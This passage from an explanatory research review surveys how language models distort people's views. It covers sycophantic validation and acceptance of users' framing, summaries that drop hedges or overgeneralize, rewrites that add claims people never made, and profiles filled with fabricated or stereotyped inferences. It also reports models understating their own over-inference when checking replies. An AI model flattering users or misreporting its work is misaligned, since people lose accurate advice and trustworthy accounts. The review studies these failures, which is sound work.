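| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

These are raw rates, with no human rate subtracted, so they can't be compared with the 46-point gap in the original study. They show that the behaviour was still common in 2026, and that in three of the four products the public sees more of it than API tests suggest. DeepSeek's overall figure hides a large reversal. It cleared both sides of a conflict in 82.3% of cases through the API but in only 43% through its app. Klem and Peters couldn't tell which features of the apps caused the differences.

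### Attempts to reduce it

When Cheng and colleagues instructed models to be less validating, the models dropped all reassurance, even where people would have offered some. Models told to be less validating only when appropriate applied the instruction to almost every reply or almost none. Asking for two opposite perspectives made GPT-4o less accepting of users' framing, though someone in distress may not want two opposing views of their problem.

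Further training was more selective. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to prefer emotional validation where people had offered it and to avoid it where they hadn't. On open advice, the model's validation rate went from 59 points above the human rate to 12 points below it. The same method barely changed the framing score, which went from 0.30 to 0.32.

Preference training data may contribute to the problem. Cheng and colleagues compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,445 advice queries from three preference datasets. Emotional validation appeared in 38% of the preferred answers and 33% of the rejected ones, and indirectness appeared in 58% and 54%, respectively. A sample of 10,000 pairs from another dataset, HH-RLHF, showed differences in the same direction. The differences are small and can't explain acceptance of the user's framing, which was no more common in the preferred answers.

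### Rates in real conversations

Benchmarks over-represent people who are in the wrong, because researchers choose such cases on purpose. Anthropic instead looked at 37,657 real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. According to the company's account, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's weblog, an automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

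Anthropic's overall rate is much lower than the averages across models in *ELEPHANT*, partly because the two count different things. *ELEPHANT* counts a reply as validating if it tells a user their feelings are understandable, but such a reply can still meet all of Anthropic's criteria. Most people who ask for guidance also haven't done anything that a crowd would condemn, so agreeing with them is often warranted. But Anthropic measured its own model with its own classifier, and a classifier given only the user's side of a quarrel may miss the same things Claude missed.

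Anthropic named relationships and spirituality as exceptions, so the rate for ethics was presumably closer to the average. The figures were public by early May 2026 and describe models that people have begun to replace. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models* reports that newer models halve the relationship rate, which would bring it to about one conversation in eight.

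### Whether models defer to users in particular

A model that changes its answer after a user disagrees may be deferring to the user, or it may be easily swayed by anyone. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) tried to distinguish the two. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, each with two options and a seven-point scale between them, and recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer. They then asked again, but first presented an answer the model had not favoured as an earlier answer from the model itself, the user or another AI. They counted the model as swayed if it now assigned the suggested answer a higher probability than the one it had originally favoured.

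No model switched to answers attributed to the user more often than to answers attributed to itself. GPT-4o switched to 91% of the planted answers when they were attributed to itself, 44% when they were attributed to the user, and 17% when they were attributed to another AI. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 19%, 12% and 7%. Two smaller models, Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, treated answers attributed to themselves and to the user alike.

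This counts against the idea that models defer to users above all else, but it doesn't show that users have no special influence. Comparing the user with another AI is a better test of that, and seven of the eight models yielded more often to the user. In the newer models the difference was only a few percentage points, and they adopted the user's answer in 11% to 14% of trials.

In a separate experiment, most models readily adopted a position one or two points from their own but seldom one four or more points away. Some agreement with users may therefore occur because the model's position was already close to theirs. Dana's rule about patients is not unusual, so a model's endorsement of it may reflect its own position.

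But a rating on a numerical scale is a weak test of sycophancy. The rating task lacks the emotional context of a conversation, such as a dying father or a distressed user. A model in conversation can also please someone without changing its verdict. It could privately rate Dana's lie as wrong and still call her view thoughtful.

A model's tendency to favor answers presented as its own also matters for restatements that it stores and rereads. The effect depended largely on the word "your" in phrases such as "your previous answer", and it was much weaker in most of the newer models. But once a model had adopted a planted answer, arguing for its original view often failed to change it back. GPT-4o kept the planted answer in 26% of such cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 47%. Wang and Koch tested the models' own moral judgments, and nobody has shown that the same thing happens with a model's account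 of a user. If it does, Dana could find it hard to get the model to drop a line about honesty as a form of care once the model treats that line as its own earlier output.

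## How summarizing and rewriting change what a person said

Shortening or smoothing a text is sometimes enough to misstate someone's ethics, because at least six common operations leave the text more coherent than its source. Applied to what Dana said, they might look like this:

- Dropping an exception: "You think lying to patients is wrong, even when the lie comforts them." This is accurate as far as it goes, but without the lie to her father, Dana seems never to have met a hard case.
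- Merging distinct reasons: Dana gave no reasons, but suppose she adds that patients need the truth to make decisions, and that a ward stops trusting a nurse who lies. "You value honesty because it respects patients" turns two reasons into one. If a patient has no decisions left to make, the first reason lapses and the second doesn't.
- Turning a case judgment into a general rule: "You believe comforting lies are acceptable when someone is dying." Dana judged one lie to one man. The rule also covers dying patients, so it contradicts what she said about them.
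- Removing a hedge: "You see a difference between the two cases." She said that she couldn't name one, and there may not be one.
- Adding a linking principle: "You see honesty as a form of care."
- Reordering remarks into premises and a conclusion: "Lying to patients is wrong. Your father was not your patient. So you were free to comfort him." Dana would accept the first two sentences, but the third doesn't follow from them, and she never based her verdict on them.

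One operation often makes another necessary. Once the model has written a rule that allows comforting lies to the dying, that rule conflicts with Dana's rule about patients. The model then has to drop one or supply a principle that reconciles them.

### Edits to argumentative essays

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked. In the second group, 28 people used it lightly or not at all, and 27 relied on it heavily to generate text. By GPT-4o's classification, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among people who wrote without AI.

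The experiment doesn't establish that the model changed anyone's conclusion. Access to the model was assigned at random, but participants chose how much to use it, and someone with no firm view about money may be more willing to let a model write the essay. Heavy users reported that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the results as people who wrote alone.

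A neutral restatement would distort Dana's view differently from one that removes her doubt. For example, "You see both sides of honesty at the bedside" leaves out her two firm verdicts, and it is consistent mainly because it commits her to so little.

Abdulhai and colleagues also studied revisions of finished drafts, which already stated the writer's position. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students had written essays for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert, and revised their drafts. The researchers gave the original drafts and the expert's comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. They asked the models to revise the essay generally, make minimal edits, correct the grammar, complete the essay from its first paragraph, or expand on its ideas.

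The students' changes were small and went in many directions, while the models made larger changes that pushed the essays in a common direction, which the researchers describe as towards support for self-driving cars. General revisions also cut pronoun use by 40% to 60%. In the essays about money, people who wrote without AI argued more from personal experience, while heavy AI users relied more on statistics and expert opinion. Dana bases her verdict about her father on personal experience, without statistics.

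One student wrote that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars, because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku removed "perhaps" and changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". Removing "perhaps" makes the student sound more certain. The reversed reason supports the opposite conclusion, which makes the argument less coherent.

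Another student listed four objections to self-driving cars: they don't eliminate accidents, people have to learn to use them, other industries lose profits, and the technology can't decide what to do in some situations. GPT-5 mini's general revision replaced the list with a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation. The revision kept the student's overall position, but a reader could no longer tell which objections the student had considered.

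The prompts probably explain some of the change. The "minimal" instruction was to rewrite the essay at a similar length, which invites more than small corrections. The expert's comments also covered claims, evidence and reasoning, so they conflicted with the request to fix the grammar when a model received both. Without the comments, grammar edits changed the essays' meaning about a third as much on one of the researchers' measures (0.012 instead of 0.033 for Gemini, and 0.013 instead of 0.042 for GPT-5 mini). If Dana asks only for grammar corrections to her reflective essay, she will probably get a lighter edit than the main results suggest.

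### Rewrites of personal stories

Dana's account of her father's death is closer to a personal story than to an essay about cars. For *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) collected 300 first-person stories, including Reddit posts, oral histories and written recollections. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story under three prompts, producing 2,700 rewrites. One prompt was to improve the story while preserving its meaning, another was to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, and the third was just to rewrite it.

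Under the first prompt, the models used about 9% fewer first-person pronouns and 31% fewer contractions. They also used fewer causal words, such as "because" and "therefore", and fewer descriptions of what the narrator did or saw at the time. They added abstract nouns, such as "realization", and hindsight phrases, such as "looking back". The changes in causal words, abstraction and hindsight were moderate, each around half a standard deviation.

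Adding hindsight is a particular risk when a model restates Dana's account, because she does not yet understand what she did. If the model changes "I told my father a comforting lie" to "Looking back, I realize that I was choosing kindness", it attributes to her an insight she said she lacked.

The prompt to preserve the author's voice reduced the average effect across 13 measures of style by 32%, but 85% of the measures still moved in the same direction. The increase in abstraction shrank by 76%, while hindsight still increased and causal words still declined. The loss of first-person pronouns shrank by only 10% to 15%. Van Nuenen suggests that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes. If Dana asked a model to keep her voice, it might therefore add less ornate phrasing but still remove many of her first-person pronouns and causal words.

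A rewrite can also add things the person never said. One storyteller had messaged a stranger who seemed unhappy, and explained that they love to keep everyone around them happy. Under the voice-preserving prompt, Claude wrote that the concern did not come from friendship "or obligation", and that the storyteller's happiness afterwards was "Not proud, not accomplished". The storyteller had mentioned neither obligation nor pride. Van Nuenen treats the passage as an example of stylization, but Claude also made new claims about why the storyteller sent the message.

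Gemini strengthened a finance executive's claim when asked only to rewrite it. The executive had called growth opportunities "so important in life". In Gemini's version, embracing unexpected opportunities is what ultimately "drives the most important growth in our lives".

### What similarity scores can miss

Van Nuenen nevertheless concluded that the rewrites mainly changed form rather than content, because they scored highly on a common test of similarity. The test uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. It then compares two lists by their cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. Rewrites by GPT-5.4 scored an average of 0.90 against their originals, compared with 0.85 for Claude and 0.84 for Gemini. Random pairs of texts scored 0.22.

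Abdulhai and colleagues used the same embedding model, MiniLM, and concluded that the meaning had changed. The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different comparisons. Van Nuenen compared the rewrites with unrelated texts, and a rewritten story about a breakup will be closer to its original than a story about someone else's job is. Abdulhai and colleagues made a stricter comparison, between the models' edits and the students' own revisions. But a large shift in an embedding can come from changes in vocabulary and tone as well as in claims. Neither comparison shows whether a particular commitment survived the rewriting.

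An edit that reverses a sentence's meaning can even score higher on similarity than a harmless one. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of two long sentences about research funding, one containing "may be available" and the other "may very well be available". Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) explains that such measures mainly reflect a text's topic, which negation doesn't change.

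People usually reverse a statement by changing a word or two, but a full restatement uses mostly new words. In the texts examined in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), average word overlap with the original was 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for faithful restatements, where 1 means the same vocabulary. In a simple comparison, reversals changed the embedding less than faithful restatements did in all 180 cases, but in a controlled comparison they changed it more in 29 of 36 cases. Embeddings therefore do reflect negation, but differences in wording can easily hide it.

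"I can say what separates the two cases" would probably score as very close to Dana's own sentence. An accurate paraphrase, such as "I have no idea why one lie seems fine to me and the other doesn't", might well score lower.

### Overgeneralization and lost hedges

Summaries of scientific research provide the best evidence on whether models turn particular findings into general claims. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: replacing a specific or quantified group with a whole category, changing a result from past to present tense, and turning a description into a recommendation. In one abstract, researchers reported that a vein procedure "was safe" and feasible in certain patients,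 but DeepSeek wrote that it "is a safe and effective treatment option".

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times higher in models' summaries of medical articles than in expert-written summaries of the same articles. Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion compared with a simple request for a summary.

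*Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated scientific conclusions and generics (unquantified claims such as "parental warmth is protective") more highly than laypeople and experts did. A model that rates broad claims as especially credible may be more likely to write them.

The same changes could turn Dana's account of one lie into "comforting lies are kind", and then into "families should put comfort first". Her rule about patients is already general, so the risk is mainly to her verdict about her father. It is unclear how far the scientific results apply to her account, though. Scientists usually hope their findings will apply beyond the people they studied, whereas Dana has said she doesn't know how far her verdict extends. Peters and Chin-Yee also finished testing in March 2025, and people now use newer models.

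More recently, Du, Lu and Qu (*Possible or Definite?*, 2026) collected 1,200 clinical documents with 9,184 expressions of certainty or doubt, such as "possible pneumonia". Three models summarized the documents for clinicians and rewrote them in plain language for patients. When the models kept a medical finding, they preserved its original level of certainty in only 34% to 46% of cases. They turned about two in five findings into definite statements and added doubt to about 2%. The patient versions did worse than the summaries, so rewriting in plain language seems to lose more information about certainty than summarizing does.

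An explicit instruction to preserve uncertain statements helped, but no model got above 63%. About a third of the expressions were confident denials, such as "no evidence of", so these figures don't measure only lost hedges. BERTScore, another automated measure of similarity, stayed around 82% throughout, so it didn't reflect the change.

When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly how certain a phrase was, it answered correctly 78% of the time, so the loss probably doesn't come mainly from a failure to understand doubt. If Dana asked, a model could tell her that she was unsure what separated the two cases, and still leave this out of her summary.

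Summaries may be especially likely to drop doubt that is expressed informally. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that shortening transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos mainly removed conversational hedges, while formal ones became relatively more prominent. Dana's "I can't say, and it bothers me" is conversational, so it might be more likely to be dropped than a philosopher's "it remains unclear whether the cases differ."

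### Moral language and disagreement

*News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) examines whether news summaries preserve an article's moral framing, meaning the choice of words that present conduct as right or wrong. If a newspaper quotes campaigners harshly condemning a climate plan, the summary "the campaigners criticized the plan" is accurate but loses the force of what they said.

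Eight media and communication experts compared summaries that Llama 3 70B had written of 24 articles and explained their preferences. Loss of moral framing accounted for 58% of the reasons they gave about plain summaries. When the prompt asked the model to preserve the framing, that share fell to 35%, but complaints that the model had added moral framing to neutral passages rose from 3% to 14%. Those complaints reached 23% when the model first made its own list of moral words to keep.

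The most successful method used a separate model, trained on human annotations, to choose which words to keep, and both complaints fell to about 2%. The percentages are rough because there were so few articles, but they suggest that asking a model in general terms to respect someone's moral outlook can lead it to add more of that outlook. The number of moral words kept did not correlate significantly with readers' ratings of how well the framing was preserved, so counting those words could not replace human judgment.

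Summaries of public opinion also lose some disagreement. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on summarizing opinions about public questions, using a scoring model trained on human ratings to judge how well each summary represented each opinion. It examined two questions more closely, with 1,000 opinions each, and found that the summaries were less representative of people who believed that most Americans disagreed with them than of everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for a question on tariffs and about 0.02 for one on how AI changes life. These people often used phrases such as "I'm not sure", which may have made their opinions easier to overlook.

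The gaps are small and concern disagreement between people. Dana's conflict is within her own view, so no majority can outweigh it. But a single doubt next to two firm verdicts could be easy to overlook for a similar reason.

None of these researchers tested how models restate one person's ethics. Liscio and colleagues came closest, but their texts were written for newspaper readers, not to work out what someone believes. The evidence on generalization and lost hedges comes mostly from science and medicine, and the evidence on dropped exceptions is indirect. The evidence on merged reasons and added principles consists only of examples, such as GPT-5 mini's treatment of the four objections and Claude's account of the storyteller's motives.

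The evidence is mixed on whether rewriting turns remarks into an argument. Abdulhai and colleagues found more analytical language in essays that models had edited, but van Nuenen found fewer causal words in rewritten stories. If Dana submits her thoughts as a reflective essay, a model may connect them with a "so" that she never wrote. It may also replace her "because" with a realization if she tells them as a story.

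## How models fill in the parts of a person they have not seen

When a model summarizes or rewrites a person's views, it starts from something the person wrote. To write a values profile or give advice on a new problem, it also has to supply views the person never mentioned. For example, if Dana asks for a profile of her ethics but has only made three remarks about lying, the model might fill the page by adding that she believes in informed consent, thinks patients may refuse treatment and puts compassion above rules.

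A language model learns from its training text which statements tend to occur together. Nurses who care about honesty with patients probably tend to support informed consent, so it is reasonable to guess that Dana does too. But if a profile contains ten such guesses, each independent and with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 11%. People's views cluster, which raises that figure, but a profile made of the most likely guess on every question still describes someone more typical than most people are. It will also look coherent, because the guesses all come from the same patterns in the training text.

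### Digital twins

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested how well a model that knows a lot about a person can predict their answers to new questions. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to over 500 questions on demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, and called the result the person's digital twin. They then put the same questions to the people and their twins in 19 new preregistered studies, with 1,784 human participants in total and 164 outcomes on subjects from privacy to political donations.

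Accuracy here is one minus the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale's range. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than other people also had twins that gave higher answers than other twins.

| Basis for the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
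|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 14 facts include religion, party and political ideology. Adding everything else made no significant difference to accuracy, although it did help the model rank people. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both, and full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, but the full twins rank the two people correctly. A model with a long record of Dana's conversations might likewise work out that she is stricter about honesty than most nurses and still misstate how strict she is.

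The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. When the researchers asked about the education of each person's father, nearly every twin answered that he had finished high school and gone no further, while the real fathers' education varied widely. A careful forecaster with little information should also guess close to the average, but it is a mistake to read such a guess as a description of an individual.

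Part of the weak correlation reflects how hard people are to predict. The researchers also trained a conventional statistical model on the same background information plus up to 650 other people's answers to the question it had to predict, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. Switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro didn't help much. The best setup they found, GPT-4.1 with its randomness set to zero, reached 0.232. Richer material may do better. An earlier project built twins from two-hour interviews and reported that the twins matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when asked again. Its data aren't public, so Peng and colleagues could not tell how much the interviews had already covered the survey's questions.

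### More consistent than the person

Some of the twins' errors made people look more reasonable than they were, which Peng and colleagues call hyper-rationality. In one sub-study, 1,323 people received a few pieces of information about a problem and could choose whether to make a rough estimate, which the researchers counted as the better answer. Only 59.4% of the people chose to estimate, compared with 99.9% of the twins. The twins reproduced how people described their own thinking moderately well, with correlations of about 0.5, and better than they reproduced what people did.

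Another sub-study, on hidden charges such as hotel resort fees, found that the twins' views followed ideology more closely than people's did. The 400 participants rated their support for government regulation of pricing on a seven-point scale. Each step towards the conservative end of a five-point ideology scale lowered support by 0.44 points among people and 0.97 points among their twins. A conservative who is angry about resort fees would probably have a twin who is less bothered by them. The researchers suspect that the model relied on the association between conservatism and free markets in its training text, but they didn't test this.

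A sub-study on sharing news comes closer to Dana's situation because it compared what people said mattered with what they did. The 300 participants rated an article's source as important, yet their choices showed no significant preference for trustworthy sources. The twins also rated the source as important, but they did prefer trustworthy ones. The researchers suggest that twins assume people behave consistently from one context to another. A model that assumed this about Dana, given only her rule about patients, would predict that she told her father the truth. The twins weren't always consistent, though, since they rated an article's number of likes as the least important feature, but 99% of them preferred articles with 2,000 likes to articles with 20.

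The most explicitly moral of these tasks was judging political donors. Each of 799 people rated ten invented acquaintances, who differed in whom they gave money to, why, and what job they had. These features explained 55% of the variation in the twins' ratings but only 18% in the people's. Some of the remaining human variation is surely carelessness, but some may come from convictions that the listed features don't capture, and the twins' ratings lacked both. People rated donors to their own party higher than non-donors, while the twins rated them lower. The twins marked down donors to the other party at least as heavily as people did. A profile written on the same assumptions would include its subject's hostility to the other party but omit their loyalty to their own.

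Completion can push people towards the extremes as well as the middle. On whether the government should raise the living standards of the poor, the twins' answers correlated well with the people's (0.62) but were more spread out, with more at the extremes. The model already had each person's party and ideology, which are strong cues on this question, and it seems to have relied on them too much. A mild supporter of redistribution could end up with a twin who supports it strongly.

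These results come from surveys in which a twin has to answer every question, but a model writing about Dana could leave out her views on informed consent.

### Claims without support

Models seldom show that restraint when the request invites detail. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) invented 150 users and gave 12 models three facts about each, such as that the user is a software engineer in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat that knocked over the coffee. They then had the models write a dating profile, plan a weekend away, write a letter of recommendation, choose a birthday gift, describe the user's home, and say what stresses the user most.

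Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models under test, extracted every claim about the user from the replies and sorted each into one of four classes:

- grounded, if it restates one of the three facts;
- reasonable, if it is a single common-sense step from them;
- stereotype, if it rests on what people in the user's job or group are supposedly like;
- fabricated, if nothing supports it.

The rate of over-inference is the share of claims in the stereotype and fabricated classes. A claim can be true of the invented user and still count as over-inference, because the model's input did not establish it. On a sample of 400 claims, a human annotator agreed with Claude 95% of the time about which ones were over-inferences.

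The rates ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, with a mean of 41.6%. About a quarter of the claims were grounded. Fabrication was about three times as common as stereotyping (31.1% of claims against 10.5%).

Over-inference varied widely by request. It was lowest for gifts, at 27.0%, because a model can choose a gift based on a hobby the user has mentioned. It was highest for descriptions of the home, at 57.8%, because the usual facts about a user don't describe their home. Some of these requests can hardly be answered without inventing details, so the overall mean is a poor estimate of over-inference in a restatement of someone's ethics. The rate for the question about stress, which at least concerns the user's inner life, was 39.8%.

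When Sun and colleagues instead asked the models to list what they could infer and mark which items the user had stated, the judge found fault with only 0.7% to 4.6% of the answers. So the models can largely distinguish evidence from guesswork when that is the task, much as Gemini could identify expressions of doubt that it dropped from medical summaries. They are less reliable when they check their own finished replies. Qwen3-8B flagged 13.0% of its claims as unsupported, far below the judge's figure. Across the 12 models, those that reported the least over-inference tended to over-infer the most, although 12 models are too few to establish this. Most models' checks still helped identify their worst replies.

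The 150 invented users were split evenly among people who fitted a stereotype, people who defied one, and people who did neither. The models made unsupported claims 44.8% of the time about people who fitted a stereotype and 37.0% of the time about people who defied one, such as a kindergarten teacher who knits and deadlifts 500 pounds. All 12 models had a higher rate for people who fitted a stereotype. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that stereotypes drive part of the over-inference. A model can draw more claims from a stereotype when the facts about a person fit it. About two-thirds of the gap came from claims in the stereotype class. But the groups weren't matched in other respects, and unusual facts may simply have given the models more to write about.

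The lower rate measures support, not truth, so it doesn't show that models describe unusual people more accurately. A stereotyped guess is more likely to be right about someone who fits the stereotype. Peng and colleagues found that twins of real people were more accurate for those with moderate political views than for those with more extreme ones. One of the benchmark's examples of a stereotypical user is a female nurse who enjoys yoga. Dana is close to that type from the start, and "She sees honesty as a form of care" would suit almost any nurse.

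### Accuracy and the impression of accuracy

Yun and colleagues let people inspect such inferences about themselves. After the month of texting with Day, participants examined a map of topics a model had drawn from their chats, the answers it gave in their voice to dilemmas, and its reasons for its answers to the values questionnaire. The questionnaire has three questions for each of 19 values, and the participants had also completed it themselves.

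The model tended to rate people too high on self-direction (independence in thought and action) and too low on tradition. Casual chat may give people more chances to show independence than attachment to custom, or the model may have started from a default picture of a young adult and failed to revise it. The participants were all in their twenties and came from the researchers' own networks, so the errors could differ for other people. Suppose Dana lied to her father because, by tradition, nobody in her family tells the dying that they are dying. A month of messages about night shifts and television might never reveal that tradition, and a model would then be likely to explain the lie as her own compassionate choice.

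The model answered dilemmas in participants' voices. Participants accepted its answers most readily when it matched both their position and how strongly they would have stated it.

The model's moderate agreement with the participants' own questionnaires is evidence about its accuracy. Of the 20 participants, 13 left convinced that AI can understand human values, but as Yun and colleagues recognise, this is evidence only about perception. In a blind comparison of two charts of their values, 15 participants preferred the one based on their own answers to the one based on the model's, so at least eight people preferred their own chart and were still convinced. People can be wrong about what they value, so their own answers aren't a perfect standard, but a model's disagreement with those answers is weak evidence that they are wrong.

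### What a stored profile does to later replies

A profile affects later conversations because the app inserts it into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. The model then writes replies that fit both the profile and the question. The model treats a guess in the profile much like a fact unless the profile labels it as a guess.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) followed 992 people who discussed their relationships with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model had no personal information. For a second group, Gemini 3.1 Pro turned an intake survey into a short description of the person, so that a score of 4 out of 5 became a phrase such as "often stays on task". For a third group, the system prompt contained a summary of the earlier conversations, and a model rewrote that summary after each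 day. Both kinds of profile restate what the person said and turn answers given on one occasion into lasting traits.

People in the two groups with profiles felt much more strongly than the control group that the model knew them and tailored its replies. Yet they felt no closer to it and rated it no more competent or useful. All three of these ratings rose over the five days in every group, so repeated use mattered more than the profile. After the first day, people in the two profile groups were less inclined than the control group to take the model's advice. The group with conversation summaries had no earlier conversations to summarise yet, so stored information can't explain the result for that group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest the cause was the extra instructions telling the model to personalise.

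The rate at which people disclosed personal details also grew faster in the group with conversation summaries, although its members didn't report being more open. If that result holds up, a profile encourages people to disclose more details that can be added to it. The study measured people's reactions, so it can't show whether the descriptions were true, and a person can feel known even when the model has filled in much of the description itself.

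Errors in a growing profile may be hard to remove. In a pilot, Sun and colleagues had models update a stored profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 ended with an average of 125 inferred attributes and dropped only 0.4% of them from one round to the next. It recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" for one user in the second round and kept the entry after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The pilot covered two invented users, and its instructions told models to keep old entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, so the growth itself is weak evidence. But the researchers found no case in which any model withdrew an inference because the user had contradicted it. If Dana's profile contained "puts compassion above rules", she might have to find and delete the entry herself, since telling the model about a rule she refused to bend might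 not remove it.

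## Why people accept restatements that are not theirs

The usual way to check a restatement is to ask the person whether it is right. If Dana reads that she sees honesty as a form of care and answers "yes, exactly", she will probably consider the matter settled. But her answer is weaker evidence the more readily she would have agreed to a wrong restatement.

### Writers who approved AI paragraphs

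Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested what people will approve as a statement of their own opinion. In the main study, 1,501 UK adults each rated their agreement with three political propositions, such as one in favour of compulsory COVID-19 vaccination, from 0 to 100. For each proposition, they also listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then received the rating, the bullet points or the paragraph, and wrote its own version. Participants had to edit this version until it reflected their opinion, then choose which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain it to someone.

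Participants edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, and most edits were minor. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases and preferred their own in 16%. Convenience doesn't explain this well, because they had already written their own paragraph. In 52% of the cases where they preferred the AI paragraph, or about a third of all cases, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own words did.

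Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. Röttger and colleagues compared how the same writer came across in each version, leaving out cases where the writer had preferred their own. On 100-point scales, the AI paragraphs made writers seem 7.8 points more confident, 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions, 9.6 points more optimistic and 3.7 points less angry. Readers also found the AI text 23.4 points more informative. Across all 20 scales, the average change was about 10 points when the model had only a rating or bullet points, and still 4.8 points when it had the writer's full paragraph and an instruction to rewrite it.

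Confidence rose most for the people who had sounded least sure. Writers at the 10th percentile of confidence gained 18.3 points, and those at the 90th gained 2.6. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since a paragraph that scores very low partly by chance tends to be followed by one that scores higher. But the AI paragraphs also varied less in confidence overall, which regression alone wouldn't produce. Dana sounds very unsure on the question she left open, so a model would probably change her tone more than most people's.

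Most writers said they didn't want AI to make their opinions seem more extreme, but they approved paragraphs that did. Other people rewarded these changes. In a further study, 802 readers decided how much of 20 pence to entrust to a paragraph's writer. They gave AI-assisted writers 2.49 pence more than unassisted ones when the AI had changed how the writer came across a lot, and 0.58 pence more when it had changed this only a little. In another study, with 7,996 readers, AI paragraphs were more persuasive than the writers' own only when the change was large.

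This seems to conflict with the finding by Abdulhai and colleagues that essays by heavy AI users more often took no side. The results probably differ because the models started from different material. Every model in the study by Röttger and colleagues received an opinion, if only as a number. In the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, people writing about money and happiness could give the model just the question, and a model given no opinion may well survey both sides. The two studies also measured different things, since an essay can take no side overall and still sound very confident. A model could easily do both when restating Dana's views, by stating her two verdicts more firmly and turning her unanswered question into a remark about balance.

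### Warnings, instructions and reranking

Röttger and colleagues then tested whether writers approved the paragraphs because they didn't know what AI tends to do. They showed some of 669 new writers a warning before they edited the AI paragraph, and again before they chose between the two versions. One warning said that AI tends to make people seem more extreme in their political opinions and less open to changing their minds. No version of the warning reliably changed how often people edited or which paragraph they preferred.

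The researchers conclude that ignorance probably isn't the explanation, but that conclusion may be too strong. A general warning doesn't identify which sentence overstates a writer's view, so writers could believe the warning and still see nothing wrong with the paragraph.

The next study, with 769 writers, changed what the models produced. All the models worked from bullet points, which had led to the most exaggeration in the main study. Without any intervention, they made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. A 113-word instruction that described the problem and told the model to preserve the writer's stance reduced this to 6.2 points, which was not a significant improvement.

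Reranking worked better, cutting the shift towards extremity by 54.6%, to 3.4 points. The researchers used the readers' ratings from the main study to train two reward models. One predicted the stance readers would see in an AI paragraph, and the other used a writer's bullet points to predict the stance readers would see in the writer's own paragraph. The writing model produced several candidates, and the system chose the one closest to the writer's predicted stance, penalizing exaggeration more than understatement.

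However, reranking lowered the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI paragraph from 58.9% to 48.8%. If they had preferred it mainly because it stated their position accurately, a more accurate version should have been more popular. Reranking also removed about 27% of the gain in confidence and a similar share of the gain in clarity, because readers who find a writer extreme also tend to find that writer confident and clear. The writers may therefore have missed the clarity rather than the exaggeration, but either way they preferred the version that misstated their position more.

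### Choice blindness

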